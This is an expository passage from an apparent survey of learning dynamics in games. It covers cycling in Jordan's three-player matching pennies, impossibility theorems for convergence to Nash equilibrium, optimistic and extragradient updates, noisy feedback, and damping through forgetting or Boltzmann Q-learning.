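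Far from the equilibrium, all three players use nearly pure strategies most of the time, and play stays near one pure profile until the losing player switches. During each stay, the log-odds of the two winners move away from zero at a rate of 1, while the loser's move back toward zero at the same rate. A player who has just switched wins for two stays, then loses for one before switching again. The losing stay must cancel what the player built up during the two winning ones, so each stay is as long as the previous two combined. The lengths therefore grow like Fibonacci numbers, and the ratio of each to the last tends to the golden ratio, about 1.618. A lap consists of six stays, so each lap takes about 18 times as long as the one before.

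Because of this growth, each player's average frequency of heads also keeps swinging between 0.19 and 0.81 instead of settling. The ring theorem of Czechowski and Piliouras rules out chaos here, however, because each player's payoff depends on only one other player.

### Earning more than at the equilibrium

Exactly two players win in every outcome of the cycle, so the total payoff approaches 2. At the equilibrium the total is only 1.5, because the players toss independent coins and all three match a quarter of the time, when nobody earns anything.

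The players also share the gains over time. As the stays lengthen, each player's average payoff moves between 0.5 and 0.81. It can't fall below 0.5 in the long run, because one of the two fixed actions always earns at least that much on average and replicator dynamics has vanishing regret.

In *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues widen the gap by giving a player M instead of 1 for showing tails while its neighbor shows heads. In the equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/(M + 1), and the total payoff is 3M/(M + 1), always below 3. On the cycle, the total is M + 1, the highest possible. With M = 7, the total is 2.6 at the equilibrium, where all three players show the same side 67% of the time, and 8 on the cycle. For M of at least 7, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that play approaches the cycle from every mixed start at which the three strategies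 are not identical.

Cycling does not always help the players. The two-road drivers do worse on a cycle than at the equilibrium because they lose when they crowd together, while the players in the ring gain from avoiding the outcomes in which everyone matches.

### A test for stable cycles

The rule that each stay equals the previous two combined is a special case of the test in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*. While the players repeat one pure outcome, every accumulated payoff changes at a constant rate, so the accumulated payoffs at the next switch are a fixed matrix times those at the last one. Multiplying these matrices around a cycle gives one matrix for the full cycle.

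A cycle passes the test if the lap matrix has one eigenvalue larger in absolute value than all the others, that eigenvalue is real and above 1, and its eigenvector gives every stay a positive length in the right order. In Jordan's game, this eigenvalue is the sixth power of the golden ratio, about 17.9. For a four-step cycle between two players, the lap matrix leaves the relevant payoffs unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1 and the cycle can persist but doesn't attract, as in matching pennies.

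With Kleinberg and colleagues' payoffs, the same calculation shows that the stays grow by a factor λ every two steps, where λ + 1/λ = 1 + M + 1/M. Since λ is at least 2.6 for every positive M, the cycle attracts nearby play even when M is below 7. The theorem in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that covers Shapley's cycle applies here too, because this cycle has more than four steps and no profitable switch leads out of it. The theorem doesn't give the size of the attracting region.

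Checking a given cycle takes polynomial time. Nobody knows whether finding a stable cycle, or deciding whether a game has one, is equally easy.

### No smooth uncoupled rule converges in every game

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell ask whether some other rule could do better. They call a rule uncoupled if each player's strategy changes in a way that depends only on the players' current strategies and that player's own payoffs. Replicator dynamics is uncoupled, but a rule that moves every player straight towards the equilibrium is not, because player 1's equilibrium strategy depends on player 3's payoffs.

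They consider only families of games in which every game has a single equilibrium, to give the rules the best chance. A rule is Nash-convergent for such a family if, in every game, it stays at the equilibrium once there and reaches it from every starting point. The rule must also be smooth, and all eigenvalues at the equilibrium must have negative real parts, so that small deviations shrink exponentially.

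They proved that for some games, including Jordan's, no uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent on any family that contains all nearby games. In the proof, they change player i's payoff for showing heads against tails from exactly 1 to a value aᵢ close to 1. Player i is then indifferent between heads and tails when its neighbor shows heads with probability aᵢ/(aᵢ + 1), so each player's payoff determines the neighbor's equilibrium strategy.

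1. Suppose an uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent for the whole family, and change only player 3's payoff. Raising a₃ from 1 to 1.083, for example, moves player 1's equilibrium probability from 0.5 to 0.52 and leaves the other two at 0.5.
2. The rule must rest at the new equilibrium, so player 1 doesn't move when the strategies are (0.52, 0.5, 0.5).
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same as in Jordan's game, so player 1 doesn't move at that point in Jordan's game either. The same holds for every probability near 0.5.
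4. Near the equilibrium of Jordan's game, player 1's speed therefore doesn't change with its own strategy. The same is true of the others, so the matrix of derivatives has zeros on its diagonal.
5. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is zero here. They can't all have negative real parts, which contradicts the assumption.

Changing a₂ as well shows that player 1's speed doesn't depend on player 3's strategy either. So near the equilibrium, each player's speed is a constant times its neighbor's distance from 1/2. If the three constants are c, d and e, the growth rates s satisfy s³ = cde. Unless one of the constants is zero, at least one cube root of cde has a positive real part, so the equilibrium is unstable. Replicator dynamics is the case c = d = e = −1/2.

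Earlier impossibility results, starting with Shapley's, concerned players who move towards better payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell don't assume this, so their result also covers more sophisticated players who know only the others' strategies and their own payoffs. Each player can use this information to tell whether it is best-responding, so the players can recognize an equilibrium, but the information isn't enough to guarantee that they reach one. Uncoupled rules can, however, reach the set of correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, "cum grano salis", that some coordination must be present either in the equilibrium concept or in the dynamics.

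### What this means for two players with two actions

The argument also works for cyclic two-by-two games. Changing column's payoffs moves x* but doesn't change row's payoffs, so a rule that stays still at every equilibrium can't change row's strategy when y = y*. Both diagonal entries are again zero and the growth rates satisfy s² = cd, so no smooth uncoupled rule can approach the mixed equilibrium exponentially in all these games.

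But with two players the growth rates can be purely imaginary, which leaves room for slower convergence. Let A = m(y − y*) and B = k(x − x*) be the players' advantages, and consider the rule

dx/dt = A − (x − 1/2)·A² and dy/dt = B − (y − 1/2)·B².

The second terms pull the players towards 1/2 only while they can gain by changing, so the terms vanish at the equilibrium and, unlike forgetting, don't shift it. In matching pennies, the squared distance from the equilibrium changes at the rate −64(x − 1/2)²(y − 1/2)², so play spirals inward. If play starts at (0.5, 0.8), the distance falls from 0.3 to about 0.035 after 100 units of time and 0.0035 after 10,000. The rule also converges in other cyclic games when play starts near the equilibrium.

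Two other exceptions need no such construction. In a family of zero-sum games, row can work out column's payoffs from its own, compute x*, and move straight to it. In continuous-time fictitious play, beliefs converge in every cyclic two-by-two game, but the theorem doesn't cover this process because it changes direction abruptly.

### Rules that know everyone's payoffs

The next impossibility result removes the restriction to uncoupled rules. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, consider any rule that moves the players continuously and deterministically, based only on their current strategies. The rule may use all the payoffs. Their example is a game due to Kohlberg and Mertens, with row's payoff first:

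| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row plays 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

This game has infinitely many equilibria because many of its payoffs are tied. The equilibria form a closed loop with six straight sides. The corners of the loop are the pure pairs (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1), and along each side one player mixes between two actions while the other keeps playing the same action.

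The result depends on the strict definition of convergence used by Milionis and colleagues, which requires the chain recurrent points to be exactly the Nash equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if play can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small jumps, similar to rounding errors. Fixed points and points on a cycle are chain recurrent.

If some rule met this requirement, the whole strategy space would flow into a thin ring around the loop of equilibria. The loop can shrink continuously to a point inside the strategy space because that space has no holes. The flow would carry the shrinking loop into the ring, where it could not shrink to a point because the ring has a hole. So some starting points must never reach the equilibria. The formal proof uses the Conley index, which records the holes around a set that attracts play.

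The definition rules out some behavior that most people would accept. If everyone moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium and stops on reaching any equilibrium, every path ends at an equilibrium. But small jumps can take play around the loop in this game, so points that are not equilibria can also be chain recurrent.

Milionis and colleagues show that this simple rule meets even the strict definition in games without such ties. They nevertheless extend the impossibility result to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the result holds for ε up to about 0.09 and covers a set of games with positive measure. A small change in the payoffs can break the loop of exact equilibria into isolated points, but the larger set of approximate equilibria still forms a ring.

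### The cost of computing one step

Players must find an equilibrium before they can use the rule that heads straight for it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that finding it is the real obstacle in games without ties. They use weaker definitions of convergence, the weakest of which requires only that every path end at some Nash equilibrium. A stronger one, uniform convergence, also requires a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until play reaches an equilibrium.

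They ask whether a convergent rule can be locally tractable, meaning that players can compute each step in polynomial time. The number of steps may still be exponential, so the known difficulty of computing equilibria doesn't settle the question. They prove three conditional results:

| Kind of rule | What a locally tractable version would imply |
|---|---|
| Heads straight for one equilibrium | P = PPAD |
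| Divides the strategy space into regions and heads for a different equilibrium in each | NP = RP |
| Any uniformly convergent rule with an easily computed Lyapunov function | PPAD = CLS |

PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, so P = PPAD would mean that equilibria are easy to compute. NP = RP would mean that randomized algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. CLS contains the PPAD problems that one can also solve by steadily improving a score, so CLS = PPAD would mean that every PPAD problem can be solved this way. Most researchers expect all three equalities to be false, but nobody has proved this.

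The first result has a short proof. One step gives a direction, and the equilibrium lies on the line in that direction. The line passes through only polynomially many faces of the strategy space. Each face determines which actions have positive probability, so finding an equilibrium there only requires solving linear equations. Anyone who could compute the step could therefore compute the equilibrium.

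The general claim that any locally tractable convergent rule would imply P = PPAD is still a conjecture. A natural way to prove it would be to query an unknown rule at polynomially many points and compute an equilibrium from the answers. Biggar and colleagues show that this can't work if P and PPAD differ, because an opponent can answer every query with tiny steps that the questioner could have computed alone, then construct a convergent rule that fits all the answers.

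None of this limits two-by-two games, because their equilibria follow from the formulas for x* and y*. The difficulty concerns games with many actions.

### Randomized search

All these impossibility results assume deterministic rules. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, let players search at random. Each player keeps one mixed strategy for a long block of rounds and occasionally tries each action. If some action earned more than the strategy by at least a set tolerance, the player draws a new strategy at random. Otherwise it keeps the old one. A player needs to see only its own payoffs and need not know that it has an opponent.

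Foster and Young prove that regret testing brings play arbitrarily close to equilibrium in any finite two-person game. With a fixed tolerance, though, a run of bad luck can always make players abandon an equilibrium. In *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, Germano and Lugosi modify the procedure so that strategies converge with probability 1 in generic games with any number of players.

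The search is slow. In Jordan's game with a tolerance of 0.05, a random triple of strategies passes all three tests only if each probability is within about 0.05 of 1/2, which happens about once in 1,000 draws. Each block needs a few thousand rounds to measure average payoffs to within 0.01, so the search takes millions of rounds. Halving the tolerance makes passing triples eight times rarer and requires blocks four times as long. In larger games, the chance that a draw passes falls exponentially with the number of free probabilities.

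Pure equilibria are easier to find. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach one whenever one exists. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, by Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), studies a rule that uses only the last round. In each round, every player randomly either best-responds to the previous round or repeats its last action. If there are many more players than actions per player, this rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the tie-free games that have one, though the paper doesn't estimate how long that takes. Neither method helps in Jordan's game, which has no pure equilibrium.

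### Rules that look ahead

Another way to avoid this problem is to let players use more than the current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell note that their differential equations depend on the past only through the current state, and suggest studying more general rules. For example, in Jordan's game, player 1 could respond to a forecast of its neighbor's strategy, x₂ + g·dx₂/dt, instead of x₂, where g is how far ahead it looks. The other players could do the same.

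Near the equilibrium, each old growth rate r then becomes r/(1 − gr). The two rates that made the equilibrium unstable, 1/4 ± i√3/4, get a negative real part if g is greater than 1, so players who look more than one unit of time ahead converge from nearby starts. In two-player matching pennies, any positive g is enough.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because how fast a player's strategy changes reveals information about that player's payoffs. But players must observe or estimate these speeds and choose a suitable g. If all payoffs are half as large, they must look twice as far ahead. If they estimate the speeds from a fast-moving average of recent play, looking more than 4 units ahead makes the estimates unstable. The calculation applies only when play starts near the equilibrium.

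### Sink equilibria

One can give up Nash equilibrium as the prediction instead of looking for better rules. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that equilibrium is a misleading way to judge Jordan-type games, since learners do much better than they would at equilibrium. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta proposed an alternative called the sink equilibrium. In their construction, an arrow runs from one pure outcome to another whenever a single player gains by making that switch. A sink equilibrium is a set of outcomes in which following the arrows can lead from any outcome to any other, but never out of the set. Every finite game has at least one.

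| Game | Sink equilibria | Typical replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two with a dominant action | the pure equilibrium | converges to it |
| Two-by-two coordination | each of the two pure equilibria | converges to one of them |
| Matching pennies | all four outcomes together | neutral loops |
| Jordan's game | the six outcomes of the cycle | approaches the cycle |

In matching pennies, the sink equilibrium does not rule out any outcome, so it is less informative than the mixed equilibrium, which at least gives the correct averages. Sink equilibria also don't guarantee good payoffs. Goemans and colleagues found games in which players do far worse in the worst sink equilibrium than in the worst Nash equilibrium.

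Biggar and colleagues propose a finer prediction that also depends on where the players start. They define the "meaning" of a game as a function that takes a probability distribution over starting strategies and returns the distribution over the attractors that replicator dynamics reaches. They conjecture that one polynomial-time algorithm can describe the attractors of any game and that another can determine which attractor play reaches from a given start. Researchers have solved an approximate version of the second problem, but both conjectures remain open.

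## Optimistic updates: what they cure and what they do not

Plain multiplicative weights spirals away from the mixed equilibrium in every cyclic game. Players can make play spiral toward the equilibrium instead by responding to a forecast of the next payoff, using only information they already receive. The same forecast makes play less stable in some other games, and even in matching pennies it fails to stabilize play when there is noise.

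### The rule

In an optimistic update, each player counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before. With x₋ and y₋ for the strategies in the previous round, optimistic multiplicative weights is

a′ = a + η·m(2y − y₋ − y*) and b′ = b + η·k(2x − x₋ − x*).

Since 2y − y₋ is y plus its latest change, row responds as if column's strategy were about to change again by the same amount. The first round has no earlier payoff to subtract, so the players use the plain rule. In the second round, they subtract the first round's payoff, which cancels it. In each later round, they subtract the previous round's payoff, which had been counted twice, so that it counts once. From the second round on, a player's log-odds are therefore its starting log-odds plus η times its total advantage from the second round through the latest, with the latest round counted twice.

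In matching pennies with η = 0.1, starting from x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, one round moves x to 0.530 and leaves y at 0.8. In the next round, the plain rule lowers column's log-odds by 0.4 × 0.030 = 0.012. The optimistic rule lowers them by 0.024, because it assumes that row will move towards heads by the same amount again.

According to Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, Popov used optimistic updates for min-max problems in 1980, before they had that name, but later researchers overlooked his result and proved weaker ones.

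### Why the forecast pulls play inwards

Near the mixed equilibrium, distance can be scaled so that the small loops of play are circles. If play is at distance r from the center on that scale, a round without the optimistic correction moves it ωr along the tangent to its circle, which leaves it about ω²r/2 farther out.

The sideways step is the current position rotated by a quarter turn and multiplied by ω. The forecast applies the same operation to the latest change in position, which was itself a sideways step of length ωr. The second quarter turn makes the extra step point straight at the equilibrium, with length ω²r. The sideways step alone moves play outward by about ω²r/2, so the two steps together bring play about ω²r/2 closer to the equilibrium.

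For exact figures, treat the position as a complex number w. The rule becomes w′ = w + iω(2w − w₋), and a solution that multiplies w by λ every round must satisfy λ² = (1 + 2iω)λ − iω. Therefore

λ = (1 + 2iω ± √(1 − 4ω²))/2.

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, derived the same eigenvalues for zero-sum games of any size, where several values of ω can occur at once. If ω is at most 1/2, the larger eigenvalue has absolute value

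√((1 + √(1 − 4ω²))/2).

This is below 1 for every positive ω. With ω = 0.1 it is 0.9949, so the distance to the equilibrium halves in about 137 rounds, whereas under the plain rule it doubles in 139. The smaller eigenvalue is about 0.1 in this case, so its effect disappears within a few rounds.

Convergence is fastest at ω = 1/2, where both eigenvalues have absolute value 0.707 and the distance halves about every two rounds in the long run. Above 1/2, the absolute value of the larger eigenvalue grows again, reaching 1 when 2ω + √(4ω² − 1) = √3, at ω = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. Beyond that, the forecast overshoots and play moves away from the equilibrium.

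In matching pennies, ω equals η, so η must stay below 0.577. The calculation uses only the product mk, so it also covers cyclic games that are not zero-sum. In the general-sum example with m = 11 and k = −8, ω is about 1.49η, so play near the equilibrium converges if η is below about 0.387. With η = 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium halves every 60 rounds.

### Convergence from distant starting points

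Eigenvalues describe play only near the equilibrium. Daskalakis and Panageas proved the first global convergence result for optimistic weights in zero-sum games, assuming a unique equilibrium, a start from the even mixture and a sufficiently small step. In their proof, the KL divergence from the equilibrium falls until play is close, and the eigenvalues then show that play converges. The step may have to be exponentially small in the size of the game, and the proof allows it to change between the two phases.

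Wei, Lee and colleagues removed the restriction to tiny steps in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (2020). If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the equilibrium is unique, the KL divergence shrinks exponentially for any fixed step up to 1/8, at a rate that depends on the game. Uniqueness is a mild assumption, since a zero-sum game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution has a unique equilibrium with probability 1. They also proved exponential convergence for optimistic gradient ascent without assuming uniqueness.

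Orabona showed in 2026 that optimistic weights does not need a unique equilibrium either. The theorem covers smooth problems in which one player minimizes a convex function and the other maximizes a concave one, provided the step size is below 1/(3L), where L measures how quickly the payoffs change with the strategies.

Popov's original argument is enough for cyclic two-by-two games. Let the base strategy be the one a player would use without the forecast. The argument tracks H, the weighted sum of KL divergences that stays constant in continuous time, at the base strategies, and adds a term for the size of the last forecast error. This total never rises. It falls in every round by an amount that depends on how far the forecast moves play. Since H is infinite at the edges of the square, play stays away from them, and it can settle only where both payoff advantages are zero. Working through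 the constants gives convergence from every mixed start if

η < 4/(3√|mk|).

The limit is 1/3 in matching pennies and 0.142 in the general-sum example. Between 0.142 and 0.387, the eigenvalues guarantee convergence in that example only from starting points near the equilibrium.

This argument fails if the equilibrium lies on the edge of the strategy space, as it can in larger games. Orabona explains that optimistic gradient ascent slows down only when it approaches an equilibrium, but optimistic weights may slow down just because it is near an edge. The 2026 proof needed a separate argument for that case.

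### The extragradient method

Korpelevich introduced the closely related extragradient method in 1976. In each round the players take a trial step, see what payoffs they would get there, then go back and take the real step using those payoffs. Near the equilibrium of a cyclic game, one round multiplies w by 1 + iω − ω², whose absolute value is √(1 − ω² + ω⁴).

| Rule | Payoff checks per round | Change in distance at ω = 0.1 | Equilibrium attracts if |
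|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 1 | doubles in 139 rounds | never |
| Optimistic weights | 1 | halves in 137 rounds | ω < 0.577 |
| Extragradient | 2 | halves in 139 rounds | ω < 1 |

The extragradient method tolerates larger steps but needs twice as many payoff evaluations. Its trial step also requires payoffs from strategies that nobody plays, so the method suits computation better than repeated play. Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues make this distinction in *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020), where they extend the local convergence of optimistic weights to convex–concave games. Wei and colleagues add that the extragradient method is not no-regret, because a hostile opponent can make its total regret grow linearly with the number of rounds.

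The second check helps when the game keeps changing. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) constructs a game that changes periodically but keeps the same equilibrium, and proves that the extragradient method converges in it while optimistic weights does not.

Suppose the two players in matching pennies swap roles every round, so that the one who wanted to match now wants to differ. The equilibrium stays at 1/2, but using the last payoff to predict the next one gives the wrong sign. With η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by 3% every two rounds under optimistic weights and by 1% under plain weights, but shrinks by 1% under the extragradient method.

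### Coordination games reverse the roles

Cheung and Piliouras extended their volume analysis to optimistic weights by first deriving a continuous-time version. In that version, each player adds η times the payoff's rate of change to its payoff, which amounts to looking one round ahead. They proved that optimistic weights contracts volume in zero-sum games and expands it in coordination games, while plain weights does the opposite.

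In two-by-two games the eigenvalues give the same pattern. When m and k have the same sign, iω becomes ω for one direction of motion and −ω for the other. After the first few rounds, a small patch around the mixed equilibrium changes in area by the following factors per round at ω = 0.1:

| | Cyclic game | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 1.0100 | 0.9900 |
| Optimistic weights | 0.9899 | 1.0099 |

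With small steps, the reversal hardly affects play in a two-by-two coordination game. Suppose both players win 1 if their coins match and lose 1 if they differ, and η = 0.1. The distance between play and the mixed equilibrium doubles every 7.3 rounds with plain weights and every 6.6 with optimistic weights. Play then approaches heads–heads or tails–tails. Near either outcome the payoffs barely change, so the forecast adds almost nothing, and log-odds move by 0.2 per round under both rules. The area of a patch in log-odds grows by only a finite factor in total, while its strategies converge to a single corner. The extreme strategies that Cheung and Piliouras warn about are pure equilibria in this game.

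With large steps, the forecast can stop players from settling. In the two-road traffic game, optimistic drivers change their log-odds by −L(2x − x₋ − x*). Setting λ = −1 in the linearized rule gives the stability limit

L·x*(1 − x*) < 2/3,

whereas plain weights allows values up to 2. For two equal roads the threshold therefore drops from L = 8 to about 2.7. At L = 6, where plain drivers converge, optimistic drivers who start with 60% on road 1 go to 45%, 73%, 11% and 98%, and they approach a cycle in which about 99% take one road on one day and the other road on the next. Their average travel cost is nearly twice the optimum. The forecast assumes that the latest change will continue, but in this game each change tends to reverse the one before.

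The same factor of three applies to two players in a coordination game with x* = 1/2 who start at x and 1 − x. Optimistic players oscillate when L is above 2.7, and plain players oscillate when L is above 8.

### A game that optimistic weights solves very slowly

The convergence theorems put no common limit on how long convergence takes. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, showed that no such limit exists, even for two-by-two zero-sum games. In their example row pays column these amounts, where δ is a small positive number:

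| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row plays 2 | 0 | 1 |

The equilibrium is x* = 1/(1 + δ) and y* = 1/(2(1 + δ)). With δ = 0.01, row plays action 1 with probability 0.990 and column with probability 0.495. Column's advantage from action 1 is (1 + δ)x − 1. This ranges from −1 to δ, so column can abandon action 1 quickly but return to it only slowly.

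The formulas for small steps show what happens with η = 0.1 when both players start at 1/2:

1. Row moves towards action 1 and column away from it. After about 130 rounds, x passes 0.990 and y has fallen to about 0.07.
2. Column now prefers action 1, but by at most 0.01, so its log-odds rise by at most 0.001 per round. It takes about 2,500 rounds for y to return to 0.495. Action 1 is better for row all this time, and row's log-odds build up to about 70.
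3. Once y passes 0.495, action 2 is better for row, but row can't switch until later payoffs have cancelled the accumulated advantage of action 1. This takes another 2,500 rounds, while y climbs to 0.92.

After about 5,100 rounds, the row player still plays action 1 with probability 0.99, although action 2 would earn 0.43 more. The row player then switches and the cycle starts again. Each cycle is slightly smaller than the one before, and play eventually converges.

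Cai and colleagues measure distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses. They prove that the gap is still above a fixed constant after a number of rounds proportional to 1/(ηδ). Since δ can be arbitrarily small, no bound that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can guarantee a small gap.

The delay occurs because follow-the-regularized-leader, near the edge of the strategy space, keeps adding up payoffs that no longer change the strategy. The proof covers several penalties, including the quadratic one, so the logarithms in multiplicative weights do not cause the delay. Gradient ascent keeps no such record, so the row player could respond as soon as y passed 0.495. After T rounds, the duality gap of optimistic gradient ascent is at most of order 1/√T, with a constant that depends only on the size of the game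 and its payoffs.

The equilibrium's position also slows the final approach. For δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the factor x*(1 − x*) reduces the turning rate ω to 0.005, so optimistic weights take about 55,000 rounds to halve a small distance from equilibrium. Gradient ascent changes probabilities directly, so its turning rate lacks this factor, and its optimistic version takes about 134 rounds.

Similarly, in programs that solve large sequential games, regret matching⁺, which corresponds to gradient ascent, does much better in practice than regret matching, which corresponds to follow-the-regularized-leader, although their regret guarantees are similar. Cai and colleagues also tried step sizes that adapt to past payoffs, which made the cycles smaller but slower. They conjecture that changing the step size can't solve the problem.

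### How slow, and by which measure

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, explain the delay by measuring how much progress each round makes. They study zero-sum games with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium and small steps. The KL divergence from the equilibrium falls in every round, by an amount between 1/20 and 5/4 of η² times the variance of the players' payoffs under their current strategies. With two actions each, that variance is

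x(1 − x)·(m(y − y*))² + y(1 − y)·(k(x − x*))².

For very small steps, optimistic updates reduce the divergence by about half of η² times the variance, while plain weights increase it by the same amount. The variance is 0.061 at the start of the game above, but at most 0.000025 on the long stretch near x = 1, because x(1 − x) is almost zero there and column's advantage is at most 0.01. Play therefore travels a long way around its loop and hardly moves inwards.

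Lazarsfeld and colleagues also sharpen the exponential rate of Wei and colleagues, but the new rate can still be exponentially small in 1/p, where p is the smallest equilibrium probability. They construct two-by-two games, with equilibria close to a corner of the square, in which play is that slow for any chosen number of rounds. This slowness applies to the long approach to equilibrium, and once play is close, the eigenvalue formula gives the speed.

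A weaker goal is for play to get close to equilibrium at some point, even if it later moves away. In 2025, Cai and colleagues proved that in two-by-two zero-sum games with a mixed equilibrium, the smallest duality gap in the first T rounds is at most of order T^(−1/6) if play starts from the even mixture. Lazarsfeld and colleagues improved this bound to roughly T^(−1/2) and conjecture that the same rate holds for larger games. In the example above, the gap is 0.005 when y crosses 0.495 after about 2,600 rounds, but 2,500 rounds later it is 0.43. To stop at the right moment, someone would have to know how much each player could gain by switching strategies.

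The improved bound limits only how much players could gain by changing strategy, and their strategies may never have been close to equilibrium. For any number of rounds T, Lazarsfeld and colleagues give a two-by-two game in which the players' probabilities differ from the equilibrium by a combined total of at least 1/3 in each of the first T rounds.

### Low regret without convergence

Optimistic updates also reduce regret, even outside zero-sum games. Cai and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich that covers games with any number of players and any payoffs. If everyone uses optimistic weights, each player's total regret over T rounds grows only like a power of log T, so the average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria at a rate close to 1/T.

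The slow game shows why such bounds don't control current play. When row could gain 0.43 by switching, action 1 still has a higher total payoff over all past rounds than action 2, and row has played it almost all the time, so row's regret is low. For small steps, each player's total regret at that point is at most about (ln 2)/η, or 7 units over 5,100 rounds. Regret compares totals, so 2,500 rounds in which action 1 was better can offset 2,500 in which it was worse.

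Outside zero-sum games, whether the strategies themselves converge depends on what causes the instability. When the step size η is small, the forecast adds an inward pull of order η² per round, which is enough to cancel the drift of the same order caused by updating in discrete rounds. But if an equilibrium already repels play in continuous time, the outward growth is of order η per round, and the forecast is too weak to stop it when η is small.

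Optimistic updates do not stabilize the equilibrium of Jordan's three-player matching pennies. With η = 0.1, small differences between the players grow by 2.6% per round under plain weights and 2.5% under optimistic weights. Changing the step size doesn't help, because with this game's growth rates the optimistic eigenvalue equation has a solution above 1 in absolute value for every η. For small η, looking one round ahead covers much less than the one unit of time that this game requires.

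If a two-by-two game has an unstable equilibrium and no pure equilibrium, the game is cyclic. In cyclic games, continuous-time play neither approaches the equilibrium nor moves away from it, and the optimistic forecast is enough to make play converge. Wang and colleagues say a general remedy for non-zero-sum games is still elusive.

### Noisy feedback

All the convergence results above assume that players observe each other's exact probabilities. If they see only which side of the coin the other player shows, optimistic weights does not converge in matching pennies at any small fixed step size. Near the equilibrium, each toss adds 4η² to the variance of a player's log-odds, while the forecast removes a fraction η² of that variance per round. The two effects balance when the variance is 4, whatever the step size. The standard deviation is then 2, and a player whose log-odds are 2 shows heads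 with probability 0.88, compared with 0.5 at equilibrium.

For small steps, the long-run distribution of x has density proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), which is highest near 0 and 1, and y independently follows the same distribution. Each player's probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 13% of rounds, and below 0.1 or above 0.9 in 41%. Optimism still improves on plain weights, under which the share of rounds spent in any closed region inside the square tends to zero.

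More information per round helps. If each player sees N tosses before updating, x varies around 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√N), the ordinary sampling error of N tosses. With 100 tosses it is 0.05. Shrinking the step is not an easy fix, because the impossibility theorem of Muthukumar and colleagues also covers optimistic rules with the best possible regret rate. Lazarsfeld and colleagues leave open how their analysis would change for players who see only the payoff of the action they took.

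## Damping: forgetting, exploration bonuses and alternating moves

Damping is a stronger remedy than optimistic updates, whose pull towards the equilibrium is weak when steps are small. It continually pulls a learner's log-odds back towards zero, where the learner plays both actions equally often. In continuous time this makes play settle in every two-by-two game, but usually not at a Nash equilibrium.

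### One rule under several names

Let τ be the strength of the damping. In log-odds, the damped replicator dynamics are

da/dt = m(y − y*) − τa and db/dt = k(x − x*) − τb.

Learners that use experience-weighted attraction with forgetting follow these equations when their steps are small. If they forget a fraction α per round and use step size η, then τ = α/η.

A bonus for randomness has the same effect. The entropy of a strategy is 0 if the strategy is pure and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if it is an even mixture. Entropy is the negative of the entropy penalty in multiplicative weights, so its slope with respect to x is −a. If row receives τ times the entropy of its strategy on top of its payoff, its advantage from action 1 becomes m(y − y*) − τa, as above. Machine-learning researchers call this entropy regularization and τ the temperature.

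Boltzmann Q-learning leads to the same equations. The player keeps an estimate Q of what each action earns, and each update replaces a fixed fraction of that estimate with the latest average payoff. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ). The log-odds between the two actions are the difference between their estimates divided by τ, so they fade as old estimates lose weight. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) credits this connection to 2003 papers by Sato and Crutchfield and by Tuyls and colleagues. In the biological interpretation, the extra term is mutation, which keeps bringing rare types back.

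### Why damped play settles

The rate of change of row's log-odds a depends on a only through the term −τa, and the rate of change of column's log-odds b depends on b only through −τb. Every patch of starting points in the (a, b) plane therefore shrinks exponentially in area at rate 2τ, to e^(−2τt) times its original size after time t.

A closed orbit is then impossible. Paths can't cross, so points that start inside the loop would stay inside it, and the region would keep its area. This is the Bendixson–Dulac criterion for flows in the plane. The same argument excludes loops made of fixed points and the paths between them. Log-odds also stay bounded, as they do for any learner that forgets. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, play must converge to a fixed point.

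Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, worked this out for all two-by-two games, including those in which the players have different temperatures. They believe an earlier report of limit cycles mistook slow convergence for cycling. This is an easy mistake to make because convergence can be very slow. In matching pennies with τ = 0.01, a lap near the equilibrium takes about 6.3 units of time and brings play only 6% closer to it.

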